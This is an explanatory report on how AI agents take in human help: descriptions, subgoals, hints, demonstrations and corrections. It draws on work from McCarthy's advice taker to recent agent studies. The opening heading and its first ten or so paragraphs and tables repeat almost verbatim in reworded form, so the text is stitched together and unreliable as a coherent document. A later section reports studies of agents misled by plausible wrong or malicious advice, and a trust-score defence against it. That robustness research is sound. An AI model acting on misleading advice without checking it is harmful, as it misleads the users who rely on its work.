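# How AI agents use hints, subgoals, demonstrations and other human help

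## What can a person tell an agent, and when can the agent use it?

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions step by step to complete a task, such as a robot that moves through a house or a language model that edits files and runs commands. Researchers have traditionally trained agents with rewards, which are numbers that score what the agent did, or with labels that name the right action in each situation. People usually help one another differently, by saying where something is, explaining what they meant, suggesting a first step, showing how to do the task or correcting a failed attempt. The helper is the person who gives an agent this kind of help, or the program that stands in for a person in an experiment.

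The computer scientist John McCarthy proposed an "advice taker", a program that people could improve "merely by making statements to it", in *Programs with Common Sense*, a paper that he and Minsky date to a symposium in November 1958. In *Reinforcement learning with human advice*, Najar and Chetouani (2020) trace the first working system of this kind to 1981. It played cards, and its advisers had to write their rules and heuristics in the programming language LISP. Users of language-model agents now give advice in ordinary sentences while the agent works. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers half a million times users interrupted Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections.

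### The robot and the rice cooker

*A Framework for Learning to Request Rich and Contextually Useful Information* (Nguyen, Bisk and Daumé, 2022) introduces a mathematical model of an agent that can ask for help. Its example is a household robot that has to find a rice cooker its owner has just bought. The robot has never seen a rice cooker and doesn't know where to look, but it can find its way to familiar landmarks such as a sink.

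The *state* in this model is the true situation at a given moment, including where the robot stands. The robot cannot access the state directly. It receives an *observation*, such as a camera image of one corner of a room, and its software may fail to recognize that the image shows a couch and that the room is a living room. The agent therefore sees only part of its situation, which is called *partial observability*. At each step the robot takes an *action*, such as turning or moving forward, the state changes, and the robot incurs a *cost*. When it declares the task finished, it incurs a further cost that measures how far it is from having completed the task. The agent aims to minimize the expected total cost. Much of the literature uses *rewards* instead and maximizes their total, which is equivalent because a reward is a negative cost.

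An agent chooses its actions using its *task policy*, π(a | b, d). This is the probability of action a, given the history b of everything the agent has observed and done so far and a description d of its goal. Nguyen and colleagues use the term "state descriptions" instead of "observations" because the same fact can reach the agent through a camera or from a person. Unless a helper takes over the controls, they can affect the agent's next action only by changing b, d or π.

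Six forms of help recur in the research. The first three examples below follow Nguyen and colleagues' own illustration.

| Form | What it is | For the robot | What it is about | Usual way in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State description | Information about the agent's present situation | "You're in the living room, by a couch" | The situation | b |
| Goal description | Information about the outcome the agent should reach | "The cooker is in the kitchen, by a sink" | The goal | d |
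| Subgoal | An intermediate outcome that brings the main goal closer | "Find the statue in the hallway first" | The route | d, for a while |
| Hint | Partial information about how to solve the task | "Try the rooms with tiled floors" | The route | b or d |
| Demonstration | An example of the task being done, as a sequence of actions | The owner steers the robot from the couch to the cooker | The route | π, through training |
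| Correction | An improved version of something the agent did or proposed | The owner replays the last stretch, with a left turn in place of the right | The quality of behaviour | π, through training |

The column on what each form is about simplifies a little. A demonstration also reveals the goal, since it ends at the cooker. A correction contains both a judgement and a piece of the route. Najar and Chetouani point out that it implies the agent's action was wrong and supplies the right one. Ratings are only about quality, as are comparisons in which a person picks the better of two behaviours. Researchers also disagree on terms. Najar and Chetouani found that some papers use "advice" for demonstrations and others use it for praise and blame, while "feedback" can mean either a score or a correction.

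The division by subject fits the behavior of working agents fairly well. Anthropic also sampled cases where Claude Code stopped on its own. In 21% of them it was gathering diagnostic information or test results, which concern the situation. In 13% it needed a vague request clarified, which concerns the goal, and in 35% it offered the user a choice between approaches, which concerns the route. Another 12% fall outside the scheme because the agent lacked a password, token or other access, which a description can't replace. Claude classified the stops itself, so the percentages are rough.

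### Help for this task and help for the next one

An agent can use a state description or a goal description immediately. The description changes b or d, and the same policy computes a different action from the changed input. A subgoal temporarily replaces d, while the main goal stays on a list that Nguyen and colleagues call the goal stack. None of this help lasts beyond the task, so a robot sent for another unfamiliar appliance next week will be no better at finding it than it was the first time.

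Training changes π. A learning algorithm uses demonstrations, corrections or ratings to adjust the policy's parameters, so that the agent acts differently in future tasks with no helper present. Nguyen's doctoral dissertation, *Enriching Communication Between Humans and AI Agents* (2022), treats training separately because learning may take many rounds of interaction to change behaviour, which is too slow for someone who wants the robot to turn round now. Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025) observe in *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* that feedback after a task interrupts nobody but does nothing for the task just completed.

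With a language-model agent, the text in the model's input serves as both b and d, so a helper can change a good deal without any training. In *The Agent's First Day* (2026), researchers wrote hints by hand for a subset of hard workplace tasks, in tiers that made the planning progressively simpler. With these hints, the average score of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rose from 0.24 to 0.83. Part of that score is due to the people who wrote the hints, since the hints supplied the high-level insights the tasks depended on and the model contributed the ability to act on them.

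Many forms can serve either purpose, but moving from one to the other can cause problems. *SPROUT* (2026), which presents a method for training software-engineering agents, describes such a problem with hints from an automatic checker rather than a person. The researchers restored an agent to an earlier point in its work and added a hint to its input. The agent often recited the hint or quoted test names and expected values from it. Because a hint is not one of the agent's own actions, the researchers had to remove it before training on the episode, which left steps that responded to a missing message. To avoid this, they wrote the guidance as a turn in the agent's own voice, with brief reasoning and real tool calls, so that nothing had to be removed.

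Advice also differs in whether someone has to be present to give it while the agent acts. Najar and Chetouani separate general advice, which holds whatever the agent is doing, from contextual advice, which depends on the moment. An owner can tell the robot before it sets off that appliances in this house are in the kitchen. But "You're in the living room" is true only for a minute or so, so somebody has to be there to say it.

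### What a reward or a single action leaves out

Nguyen and colleagues call rewards and single actions "low-bandwidth" media, and the standard learning rule shows why for rewards. In policy-gradient reinforcement learning, a common family of training methods, the agent carries out a whole attempt e and receives a total reward R. The algorithm then moves the policy's parameters in the direction

R × ∇ log P(e),

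where P(e) is the probability that the policy produces that attempt and ∇ log P(e) is the direction in which a change of parameters would make the attempt more likely. A positive R therefore makes the same attempt more likely and a negative R makes it less likely. If the robot ends up in the bathroom and the owner scores the attempt at minus one, the robot becomes less inclined to repeat that walk. The number contains nothing about the kitchen, and nothing about which of thirty turns was the bad one.

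In Nguyen's dissertation, a person teaches an agent by describing what it did instead of scoring it. If a robot is asked for a mug and brings a spoon, for example, the person says "bring a spoon". The robot now has a correct pairing of words and behaviour, which it can use when somebody does want a spoon. Nguyen tried the method on agents that had to translate instructions into regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text. The teacher was a program that had no knowledge of regular expressions and only described results. The agent it taught reached a success rate of 88%, while an agent that learned from rewards stayed at 0%. The 0% may not reflect how well rewards work in general, because the agent may have almost never found a right answer and so had almost no reward to learn from.

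## What can a person tell an agent, and when can the agent use it?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that chooses actions step by step to complete a task, such as a robot that moves through a house or a language model that edits files and runs commands. Researchers have traditionally trained agents with rewards (numbers that score what the agent did) or with labels giving the right action in each situation. People usually help one another in other ways, such as saying where something is, explaining what they meant, suggesting a first step, demonstrating the task or correcting a failed attempt. A helper is a person who gives an agent this kind of help, or a program that stands in for that person in an experiment.

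In *Programs with Common Sense*, which McCarthy and Minsky date to a November 1958 symposium, the computer scientist John McCarthy proposed an "advice taker", a program that people could improve "merely by making statements to it". Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement learning with human advice*, trace the first working system of this kind to 1981. It played cards, and its advisers had to write their rules and heuristics in the programming language LISP. Users of language-model agents now give advice in ordinary sentences while the agent works. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers half a million user interruptions of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections.

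### The robot and the rice cooker

*A Framework for Learning to Request Rich and Contextually Useful Information* (Nguyen, Bisk and Daumé, 2022) introduces a mathematical model of an agent that can ask for help. Its example is a household robot that has to find a rice cooker its owner has just bought. The robot has never come across a rice cooker and doesn't know where to look, but it can find its way to familiar landmarks such as a sink.

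The *state* in this model is the true situation at a given moment, including where the robot stands. The robot can't access the state directly. It receives an *observation*, such as a camera image of one corner of a room, and its software may not recognize that the image shows a couch or that the room is a living room. This is called *partial observability*, because the agent sees only part of its situation. At each step the robot takes an *action*, such as turning or moving forward, the state changes, and the robot incurs a *cost*. When it declares the task finished, it incurs a further cost that measures how far it is from having completed the task. The agent tries to minimize its expected total cost. Much of the literature instead maximizes total *reward*, which is equivalent if a reward is treated as a negative cost.

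The agent picks its actions using a rule called its *task policy*, written π(a | b, d). This is the probability of action a, given the history b of everything the agent has observed and done so far and a description d of its goal. Nguyen and colleagues use the term "state descriptions" where others would say "observations", because the same fact can reach the agent through a camera or from a person. Without taking over the controls, a helper can affect the agent's next action only by changing b, d or π.

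Six forms of help recur in the research. The first three examples below follow Nguyen and colleagues' own illustration.

| Form | What it is | For the robot | What it is about | Usual way in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State description | Information about the agent's present situation | "You're in the living room, by a couch" | The situation | b |
| Goal description | Information about the outcome the agent should reach | "The cooker is in the kitchen, by a sink" | The goal | d |
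| Subgoal | An intermediate outcome that brings the main goal closer | "Find the statue in the hallway first" | The route | d, for a while |
| Hint | Partial information about how to solve the task | "Try the rooms with tiled floors" | The route | b or d |
| Demonstration | An example of how to do the task, as a sequence of actions | The owner steers the robot from the couch to the cooker | The route | π, through training |
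| Correction | An improved version of something the agent did or proposed | The owner replays the last stretch, with a left turn in place of the right | The quality of behaviour | π, through training |

The column on what each form is about simplifies a little. A demonstration also shows the goal, since it ends at the cooker. Najar and Chetouani point out that a correction implies the agent's action was wrong and then supplies the right one, so it conveys both a judgement and part of the route. Ratings are only about quality, as are comparisons in which a person picks the better of two behaviours. Researchers also use these terms differently. Najar and Chetouani found papers that use "advice" for demonstrations and others that use it for praise and blame, while "feedback" can mean either a score or a correction.

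The division by subject is a fairly good fit for the reasons a working agent stops. Anthropic also sampled cases where Claude Code stopped without being interrupted. In 21% of them it was gathering diagnostic information or test results, which concern the situation. In 13% it asked the user to clarify a vague request, which concerns the goal, and in 35% it offered a choice between approaches, which concerns the route. Another 12% fall outside the scheme because the agent lacked a password, a token or other access, which a description can't replace. Claude classified the stops, so the percentages are rough.

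### Help for this task and help for the next one

An agent can use a state description or a goal description immediately, because it changes b or d and the same policy then computes a different action. A subgoal temporarily replaces d, while the main goal stays on a list that Nguyen and colleagues call the goal stack. None of this help outlasts the task, so a robot sent to find another unfamiliar appliance next week will be as lost as it was the first time.

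Training changes the policy π itself. A learning algorithm uses demonstrations, corrections or ratings to adjust the policy's parameters, so that the agent acts differently in future tasks with no helper present. Nguyen (2022), in the doctoral dissertation *Enriching Communication Between Humans and AI Agents*, keeps the two apart because learning may take many rounds of interaction to change behaviour, which doesn't help someone who wants the robot to turn round now. Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025) observe in *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* that feedback given after a task interrupts nobody but does nothing for the task just completed.

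With a language-model agent, the text in the model's input serves as both b and d, so a helper can change a good deal without any training. In *The Agent's First Day* (2026), researchers wrote hints by hand for a subset of hard workplace tasks, in tiers that made the planning progressively simpler. With these hints, the average score of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rose from 0.24 to 0.83. The hints contained crucial insights about how to plan the work, so part of that score is due to the people who wrote them and part to the model's ability to act on them.

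Many forms of help can serve either purpose, but switching from one purpose to the other can cause problems. *SPROUT* (2026), which presents a method for training software-engineering agents, reports this problem with hints that came from an automatic checker rather than a person. When an agent was restored to an earlier point in its work and given a hint in its input, it often recited the hint or quoted test names and expected values from it. The hint was not one of the agent's own actions, so it had to be removed before training, which left steps that responded to a missing message. The solution was to write the guidance as a turn in the agent's own voice, with brief reasoning and real tool calls, so that the input contained no outside message to remove.

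Some advice also requires a person to be present while the agent works. Najar and Chetouani distinguish general advice, which holds whatever the agent is doing, from contextual advice, which depends on the moment. An owner can tell the robot before it sets off that appliances in this house are in the kitchen. But "You're in the living room" is true for only a minute or so, so someone has to be there to say it.

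### What a reward or a single action leaves out

Nguyen and colleagues call rewards and single actions "low-bandwidth" media, and for rewards a standard learning rule shows why. In policy-gradient reinforcement learning, a common family of training methods, the agent carries out a whole attempt e and receives a total reward R. The algorithm then moves the policy's parameters in the direction

R × ∇ log P(e),

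where P(e) is the probability that the policy produces that attempt, and ∇ log P(e) is the change of parameters that would make the attempt more likely. A positive R therefore makes the same attempt more likely and a negative R makes it less likely. If the robot ends up in the bathroom and the owner scores the attempt at minus one, the robot becomes less inclined to repeat that walk. The number contains nothing about the kitchen, and nothing about which of the many turns was the bad one.

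Nguyen's dissertation tests a method in which a person describes what an agent did instead of scoring it. If a robot is asked for a mug and brings a spoon, the person says "bring a spoon". The robot can then use this correct pairing of words and behaviour when somebody does want a spoon. In the experiment, agents had to translate instructions into regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text. The teacher was a program that had no knowledge of regular expressions and only described results. The agent it taught reached a success rate of 88%, while an agent that learned from rewards stayed at 0%. The 0% probably overstates how weak rewards are in general, because that agent may have found right answers too rarely to learn from them.

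A single advised action has a different shortcoming. "Turn left" may be correct, but after turning, the robot needs another instruction at the next doorway. "In the kitchen, by a sink" is relevant to every step until the robot arrives. McCarthy made much the same argument in 1958 for telling programs facts as well as giving them orders. A program can combine a new fact with what it already has, and the instructor needs to know less about the program's previous state. McCarthy also granted that a program carries out orders faster and needs no prior knowledge to follow them.

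A description helps the robot only if the robot's policy can turn it into the right moves. Nguyen and colleagues define the *common ground* of agent and helper as the inputs on which the agent's policy and the helper's ideal policy choose the same actions. If "kitchen" lies outside the common ground, the robot can't use the richer message, but it can still follow "turn left".

A hint can combine an advised action with its purpose. In *JEF-Hinter* (2025), a project on agents that operate websites, the model proposed a list of actions at each step. Human annotators picked the right action if it was listed and otherwise wrote a hint, which the model used to produce a new list. One hint told the model to click on "choose field" so that it could then select "Assigned to". A record of clicks would not include that purpose.

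### What richer help costs the helper

Nguyen notes that a teacher has to be familiar with the agent's own actions to give a demonstration, which may mean training people to control a robot. Almost anyone can give a score, but this saves less effort than it seems to, because learning from rewards in theory takes more interactions than learning from demonstrations. To give a correction, a person also has to imagine a course of events that did not happen and then show or describe it, according to Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*. Zou and colleagues divide users into "lazy" ones, who offer a rating or a yes or no, and "informative" ones, who demonstrate, explain or take over part of the task.

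More effort from the person does not always give the agent more useful information, though. *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (Woodward, Finn and Hausman, 2019) gives the example of a robot unloading a dishwasher. Pointing at the right drawer may be enough, and a full demonstration may give the robot more information than it needs. In one of the paper's simulations, two programs, a "principal" and an assistant, had to collect one of two kinds of object from a small grid. Only the principal had information about which kind, and each of its moves reduced the pair's score by 0.4 points. After joint training, the assistant could infer the kind from the principal's behaviour, and the pair averaged 3.6 points, compared with 1.2 for a principal acting alone. People who later took the principal's place also scored significantly higher with the assistant than without it. The tasks were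 tiny, and much of the pair's common ground came from the assistant's earlier practice on many similar tasks.

### Nine ways in which feedback differs

Metz and colleagues surveyed 141 papers published from 2008 to 2024 and identified nine dimensions along which human feedback varies. Their running example is also a household robot.

| Dimension | Values | In the household |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Evaluate, instruct, describe, none | "I liked that"; "use another cleaner"; "wood needs a special cleaner"; a grimace |
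| Expression | Explicit, implicit | A score in an app; a gesture or a spoken remark |
| Engagement | Proactive, reactive | The owner breaks in; the robot asks for a rating |
| Target relation | Absolute, relative | "You dusted badly"; "you dusted better than last time" |
| Content level | Instance, feature, meta | A score for one action; a liking for blue pillows; "my eyesight is bad" |
| Target actuality | Observed, hypothetical | "You wet the carpet"; "if you're carrying a mop, go round the carpet" |
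| Temporal granularity | Step, segment, episode, entire behaviour | One fold; one shirt; today's laundry; "never fold shirts" |
| Choice set size | Binary, discrete, infinite | Thumbs up or down; five out of ten; a push on the robot's arm |
| Exclusivity | Single source, mixed | One owner's word; several residents who disagree |

The dimensions separate forms of help that look alike. Demonstrations and corrections both instruct, but a correction refers to behaviour the person has just watched, while a demonstration doesn't depend on earlier behaviour and can show something the agent has never done. Some of the dimensions also change what a learning algorithm can infer. If the owner can speak up at any time, the algorithm can treat silence as agreement, and it should give a rare complaint more weight than a score the robot asked for.

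The taxonomy is mainly for training a reward model, which is a learned estimate of what people value. Metz and colleagues therefore reduce each usable piece of feedback to a target, meaning some behaviour or a feature of it, and a value for that target. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) develops this approach for six types of feedback, using a choice model, which is an assumption about how a person's wishes determine, with some error, the feedback they give. Goal descriptions, demonstrations and corrections all fit this format, but state descriptions do not, and none of the fourteen established types that Metz and colleagues classify is a state description. "You're in the living room" is of little use to a reward model because it puts no value on anything the robot did or might do, though a lost robot may need that information before any other help.

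## How does an agent act on a description, a hint or a subgoal in the middle of a task?

A lost robot that is told "You're in the living room" has to use that information to choose a better next action with the skills it already has, because it won't be retrained in the middle of a task. Nguyen and colleagues call this the *listener problem*. Their solution leaves the task policy π(a | b, d) unchanged and uses a separate rule for each kind of message to change the history b or the goal description d.

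The assumed helper is always available and knows the robot's true position, the true goal and the best action in every situation, which is more than most people would know. It uses this knowledge to describe places and to propose subgoals on the way to the robot's current goal.

### What happens to a message

A description of the present situation joins the history. The policy is a neural network that keeps a running summary of what the robot has observed and done, and each new description m updates that summary:

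b′ = f(b, m),

where f is the updating rule that the network learned in training. With a goal description there is nothing to add up: the new description d′ takes the place of d, and the old one is gone. The robot then computes π(a | b′, d′) for every available action and takes the most probable one.

This makes a mistake about the goal easier to undo than a mistake about the situation. If the owner says "by the sink" and then "sorry, by the fridge", the second description replaces the first. If the owner says "you're in the living room" when the robot is in the study, a later correction is added to the history, but the error stays there too. The correction then helps only if the network has learned to give the later message more weight.

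### The rice-cooker task, step by step

A subgoal requires the robot to keep track of more, because it has to return to the rice cooker afterwards. It does this with the goal stack, where entries are added and removed only at the top. The robot can read the description in each entry but doesn't know the true location it refers to, and its policy receives only the top description as d. Their rice-cooker example runs as follows.

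| Where the robot is | What it does | What changes | Stack afterwards, top entry first |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | Asks about the goal | A fuller description replaces "a rice cooker" | Cooker, in the kitchen by a sink |
| By the couch | Asks where it is | "Living room, by a couch" joins the history | Cooker, in the kitchen by a sink |
| Further on, and stuck | Asks for a subgoal | A new entry goes on top | Statue, in the hallway; cooker, in the kitchen by a sink |
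| At the statue | Judges the subgoal done | The top entry goes | Cooker, in the kitchen by a sink |
| At the cooker | Judges the main goal done | The last entry goes and the task ends | Empty |

While the statue is on top, the policy works from "find the statue in the hallway" and gets no information about the kitchen. This helps because the robot can manage the short trip but not yet the long one. In the experiments, a program played the helper in simulated houses. It found the shortest path to the current goal and picked a point about halfway along it, up to a maximum distance. If the robot was already next to that point, the helper described the next move instead.

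The robot has to decide when it has reached the statue, and it can be wrong. Suppose it comes across a coat stand in a doorway, takes it for the statue and declares the subgoal done. The statue's entry disappears, "in the kitchen, by a sink" is on top again, and the robot sets off for the kitchen from a place the helper didn't intend. Nothing in the model alerts it to the mistake. Nguyen and colleagues judge the robot only on the main goal, so they don't penalize the mistake itself, but it leads to extra steps or a failed search later. The robot can still recover by asking for another subgoal, which the helper works out from the robot's true position.

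Missing the statue altogether may be worse. If the robot walks past without recognizing it, the statue stays on top of the stack. Since the helper's answers about the goal concern whatever is on top, asking for clarification would bring a fuller description of the statue, not of the cooker. In the main experiments the stack could hold only two entries, so the robot could not ask for another subgoal either. It would keep looking until it wrongly declared the statue found or ran out of steps. A wrong judgement about the main goal is final, because an empty stack ends the task. The robot then receives a penalty equal to the length of the shortest path it still had to walk.

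A system can make such judgements less abrupt by expressing its doubt as a number. Luo, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Rational Subgoals from Demonstrations and Instructions*, define a subgoal as a classifier, a function G that takes a state s and returns a number between 0 and 1 for how likely it is that the subgoal holds there. Their planner can switch from subgoal v to the next subgoal w in any state, but it pays

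−λ [log G_v(s) + log(1 − G_w(s))],

where λ sets how much these judgements matter. The cost is close to zero if v clearly holds and w clearly doesn't yet. Take λ = 1 and G_w(s) = 0.1. With G_v(s) = 0.9 the switch costs about 0.21, and with G_v(s) = 0.1 it costs about 2.41. In one of their examples an ordinary action costs 0.1, so at that price the planner would accept up to 22 more actions to reach the more convincing state before moving on.

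Unlike the lost robot, that planner sees the complete state of its world and knows what every action will do. It would still make the coat-stand mistake if its classifier were confidently wrong about coat stands. But the comparison does reveal a limit of the stack. Luo and colleagues require only that the agent *complete* the subgoals in order, so an agent that has to mine gold and then build a boat can collect wood for the boat on its way to the gold. A policy that receives only the top description can't plan this detour, because it has no information about the boat.

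### Common ground

A message helps only if it brings the robot onto common ground with the helper. If π\* is the helper's policy, which always chooses the best action, the common ground is the set

C = {(b, d) : π(a | b, d) = π\*(a | b, d) for every action a}.

A useful message therefore moves the robot from an input outside C to one inside it. Suppose the robot is at a junction where the correct move is left. Before the owner speaks, its policy gives left a probability of 0.3, straight on 0.4 and right 0.3, so it goes straight on. After "you're in the living room, by a couch", the same policy gives left 0.95, and the robot turns left. The new input is still strictly outside C, because the helper's policy would give left a probability of 1. The definition is stricter than necessary, since the robot only has to rank the correct action highest.

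The common ground C contains pairs of a history and a goal, so whether a robot understands a message depends on its history as well as its vocabulary. A robot may know what a kitchen is and still be unable to find its way to one from two floors up. "In the kitchen" would then be outside the common ground upstairs and inside it once the robot reached the right corridor. A robot that understood a message once may therefore not understand it everywhere, though people who give it directions might assume it will.

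A message outside C can affect what the agent does, but not reliably. A neural network returns probabilities even for a description unlike anything in its training, but training did nothing to make those probabilities sensible. If the owner says "it's next to the bain-marie" and the robot has never encountered the word "bain-marie", it may ignore the message, turn at random or happen to go the right way. The owner can't predict which, and a clearer or more detailed sentence about the bain-marie may not help.

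The simulation ensures that the robot and its helper describe places in the same way. Nguyen and colleagues first trained the task policy to imitate the shortest route, using full descriptions that gave the room's name and the name, distance and direction of up to 20 objects within five metres. To mimic poor vision in a real home, they then removed the room name from the robot's view of its surroundings, along with every object outside the 100 most common of roughly 1,000 types. When the robot asked where it was, the helper gave back the full description, the kind of input the policy had been trained on. A real owner would name one or two objects and give no distances, so we can't tell from the results how much of an ordinary sentence the robot could have used.

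Even a perfectly clear subgoal does little for a robot that can't reach it. In unfamiliar houses, the robot that had learned when to ask succeeded in 19.8% of tasks, while a version that could carry out any subgoal flawlessly succeeded in 92.6%.

Designers can enable a robot to understand more kinds of help by training its policy on new kinds of description or by building a network that accepts other inputs, such as images. They have to do this before deployment.

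### Learning how far to trust a hint

The robot so far takes every description at face value, which is reasonable when the helper is always right. A hint from a less dependable source calls for something else, and an agent can learn how far to trust it if the hint is one input among several. Jain and Grossmann (2025), in *Guiding Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Through LLM-Augmented Observations*, trained agents in this way. In place of the ordinary observation o, each agent received

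o′ = {o, h, h_avail},

where h is a hint and h_avail is a flag that equals 1 when a hint is present and 0 when it isn't. Without the flag, the agent would have to guess whether a neutral value of h was advice to do nothing or an absence of advice.

The language model Llama3-70b, rather than a person, gave the hints. Every few steps it received a map of the room drawn in text characters, the agent's last five actions and the task, and it recommended the next action. The agent was free to ignore the hints, and through a policy-gradient method it learned to follow them in situations where doing so tended to lead to reward and to ignore them where they tended to mislead. How much the agent relies on the hints is part of its learned policy rather than a separate number, and it can vary from one situation to another.

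Jain and Grossmann tested the idea on three tasks from BabyAI, a set of small grid worlds with written missions. The table gives the percentage of tasks the agents completed after training. The perfect hints came from BabyAI's optimal planner.

| Task | No hints | Hint every 10 steps | Hint every 5 steps | Perfect hint every 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the only object in a room | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
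| Go to a particular door | 74.2 | 74.3 | 75.0 | 96.4 |
| Pick up an object identified by its location | 17.2 | 18.9 | 29.5 | 42.1 |

Hints also sped up learning on the easiest task, where agents reached 50% success after 120,000 frames of experience with hints and 1.08 million without. In a hand-checked sample of 30 hints, 73% matched the optimal action. The model seems to have erred mainly by misreading the map, since it understood the situation correctly in 76% of cases and usually reasoned soundly when it did.

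On the hardest task, hints helped less when the agents also received the text of their mission. Success rose from 15.9% without hints to 20.4% with them, a gain of 4.5 points compared with 12.3 in the table. The language model always had the mission text, so its hints may have helped partly by telling agents without that text which object to pick up. In this report's terms, such a hint would be partly a goal description. Even with perfect hints, success stayed far below 100%, and an agent that is given the right move at one step in five still has to find the other four itself.

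Subgoals such as "go next to the object" gave no improvement over the agent without hints, even when they were perfect. The learning curves for this comparison come from the easiest task, so subgoals might still help on a harder one. A lack of common ground probably explains the result. An agent at the start of training can't yet walk to an object, so it can't act on the subgoal, but it can act on "turn left" straight away.

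This kind of trust depends on the adviser the agent had in training. If a better or worse adviser supplies the hints later, the policy will keep treating them as it treated Llama3-70b's unless someone retrains it.

### When the help arrives as text

A language-model agent can receive a hint as ordinary text in its input, with no special field for it. *Asking Before Acting* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) formalizes this by adding every possible question to the agent's set of actions and every possible answer to its set of states. When the agent asks "where is the notebook?", the reply goes at the end of the model's input like any other observation, and the model chooses its next action from that extended input.

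The agent was prompted to ask questions with a few worked examples, each with a short explanation of why the question was necessary. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulated household, GPT-3.5 completed 64% of tasks in familiar settings and 65% in unfamiliar ones with ReAct, a common method that alternates between reasoning and acting. When it could also ask questions and get answers, it completed 84% and 85%. The answers came from a second language model that had a paragraph listing where everything was, so the agent was never tested with a helper that lacked this information.

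Text also lets a helper explain how the agent should use the help. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026), a project on steering language-model agents, includes several such messages, written by other models rather than people. One is a critique of the agent's work, with an instruction to run a corrected step next. Another contains code for the agent to execute unchanged before it returns to its task. A third describes mistakes the agent has made on other tasks, which it should keep in mind until the end of the current one. Nguyen and colleagues' robot would need a separate rule for how to use each kind of message and how long it applies. A language-model agent gets that rule from the message itself and usually needs no further training to follow it.

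Text ensures that the model receives whatever a person types, but the model may not be able to use it. The common ground between them still depends on what the model can do with the message.

### Turning an expert's advice into a plan

Wang, He and Lu (2026), in *Requesting Expert Reasoning*, built a system called AHCE to address this problem. Their agent plays Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft tools from them. A language model, Qwen-plus, breaks each task into smaller ones, and a separate program that sees only the screen carries them out. Without help, the agent typically failed in two ways. It tried to mine stone with bare hands, which the game doesn't allow, and once it had a pickaxe, it sometimes wandered on the surface without finding stone. A human player would tell it to "dig down", which is correct but leaves out the tool, the order of the steps and what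 to do afterwards.

AHCE works in three stages:

1. The agent tries to correct itself. If it runs out of time on subtasks more than three times in a row, the system calls for a human expert.
2. A second language model talks to the expert. It reasons about the failure, asks a question, reads the answer and asks again if something is missing, until it can write a complete plan.
3. The plan goes into the planner's standing instructions, where it works like a temporary piece of knowledge ("use a wooden pickaxe for stone"). For some phrases, such as "get out of the desert", the system also triggers a movement that the researchers programmed in advance.

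Wang and colleagues trained the model in the middle stage on MuSiQue, a collection of questions, none about Minecraft, whose answers require several facts from different places. The model learned to look up one fact, think, and then look up the next. In the game, it got its facts from a person instead. AHCE leaves the planner unchanged and rewrites the person's message into a form the planner can use, whereas Nguyen and colleagues would train the policy to interpret a new kind of message.

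Ten people with Minecraft experience served as experts on 15 tasks. The researchers compared the full system with the agent alone and with a simpler version that showed the expert the agent's raw activity log and asked for guidance.

| | Success, medium tasks | Success, hard tasks | Expert's time per hard task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 64% | 10% | none |
| Expert reads the raw log | 86% | 68% | 310 seconds |
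| Full system, smaller dialogue model | 94% | 78% | 122 seconds |
| Full system, larger dialogue model | 96% | 82% | 79 seconds |

Wang and colleagues report gains of 32% on medium tasks and nearly 70% on hard ones, both in percentage points. Having an expert at all accounts for 58 of the 72 points gained on hard tasks. The dialogue added the other 14 and cut the expert's time by about three quarters. I wouldn't credit all of that to the better plan, because the two versions differ in both who writes the plan and what the expert reads. Answering a specific question is quicker than working out from a log what went wrong, and it may also lead to better advice.

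### What the text leaves unchecked

Unlike the Minecraft experts, who knew the game, users often don't know what is wrong with their own software. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), a study of errors by language-model agents, observes that bug reports often include the user's theory of the cause anyway, and that a wrong theory frequently misleads the agent. A goal stack gives each message a fixed role, but a model reading text has to work out whether a sentence is a fact, an order or a guess, and nothing requires it to check.

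In *XYEval*, Wu, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) added a plausible but wrong suggestion, such as "I think the issue is in...", to tasks from six existing benchmarks. The original instruction and the correct solution stayed valid, so an agent could safely ignore the suggestion. All five models did worse on most of the benchmarks. The largest fall was on a set of command-line tasks, where Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped from 67.4% to 36.0%, while Claude Opus 4.8 dropped only from 67.9% to 61.7%. For most of the benchmarks, the program that wrote the suggestions had access to the right answer, which probably made them more convincing than an ordinary user's mistakes.

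Some agents also lost track of where the user's suggestion came from and restated it as their own hypothesis. A general warning about misleading suggestions reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's loss on the command-line tasks from 46.7% to 18.3% of its original score, but didn't help it on a set of real software bugs. Running the software's tests was a better safeguard. Even when instructed always to follow the wrong suggestion, agents still solved between 50% and 61% of those bugs, because failing tests showed that the suggestion didn't work. A robot in a hallway that is told "the kitchen is on your left" can only check by going to look.

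Models can often recognize bad advice when asked to rate it. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) gave six models a language model as an adviser on 24 tasks that involved choosing safe downloads, honest sales listings and sound code. Good advice raised the average success rate by 19.9 points, and malicious advice lowered it by 40.6. Yet when the researchers asked the models to rate the advised action from −1 to 1, the average was 0.54 for good advice and −0.47 for malicious advice. When they weren't asked for a rating, the models seem to have acted on the advice before weighing it.

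The researchers then built this question into the agent. One query extracts the advised action, another rates it without seeing the adviser's words, and a third picks an action as if there had been no advice. The rating v updates a trust score λ, which starts at 0.5:

p = (1 + v)λ / [(1 + v)λ + (1 − v)(1 − λ)],

λ′ = λ + ½|v|(p − λ).

Here p is the probability that the adviser is helpful, given the rating. The agent follows the advice if λ′ is greater than τ, an estimate of how often the agent succeeds alone. Otherwise it ignores the advice. A rating of −0.8 gives p = 0.1 and lowers trust to 0.34. Unlike the trust that Jain and Grossmann's agents learned, this trust score can change during a task.

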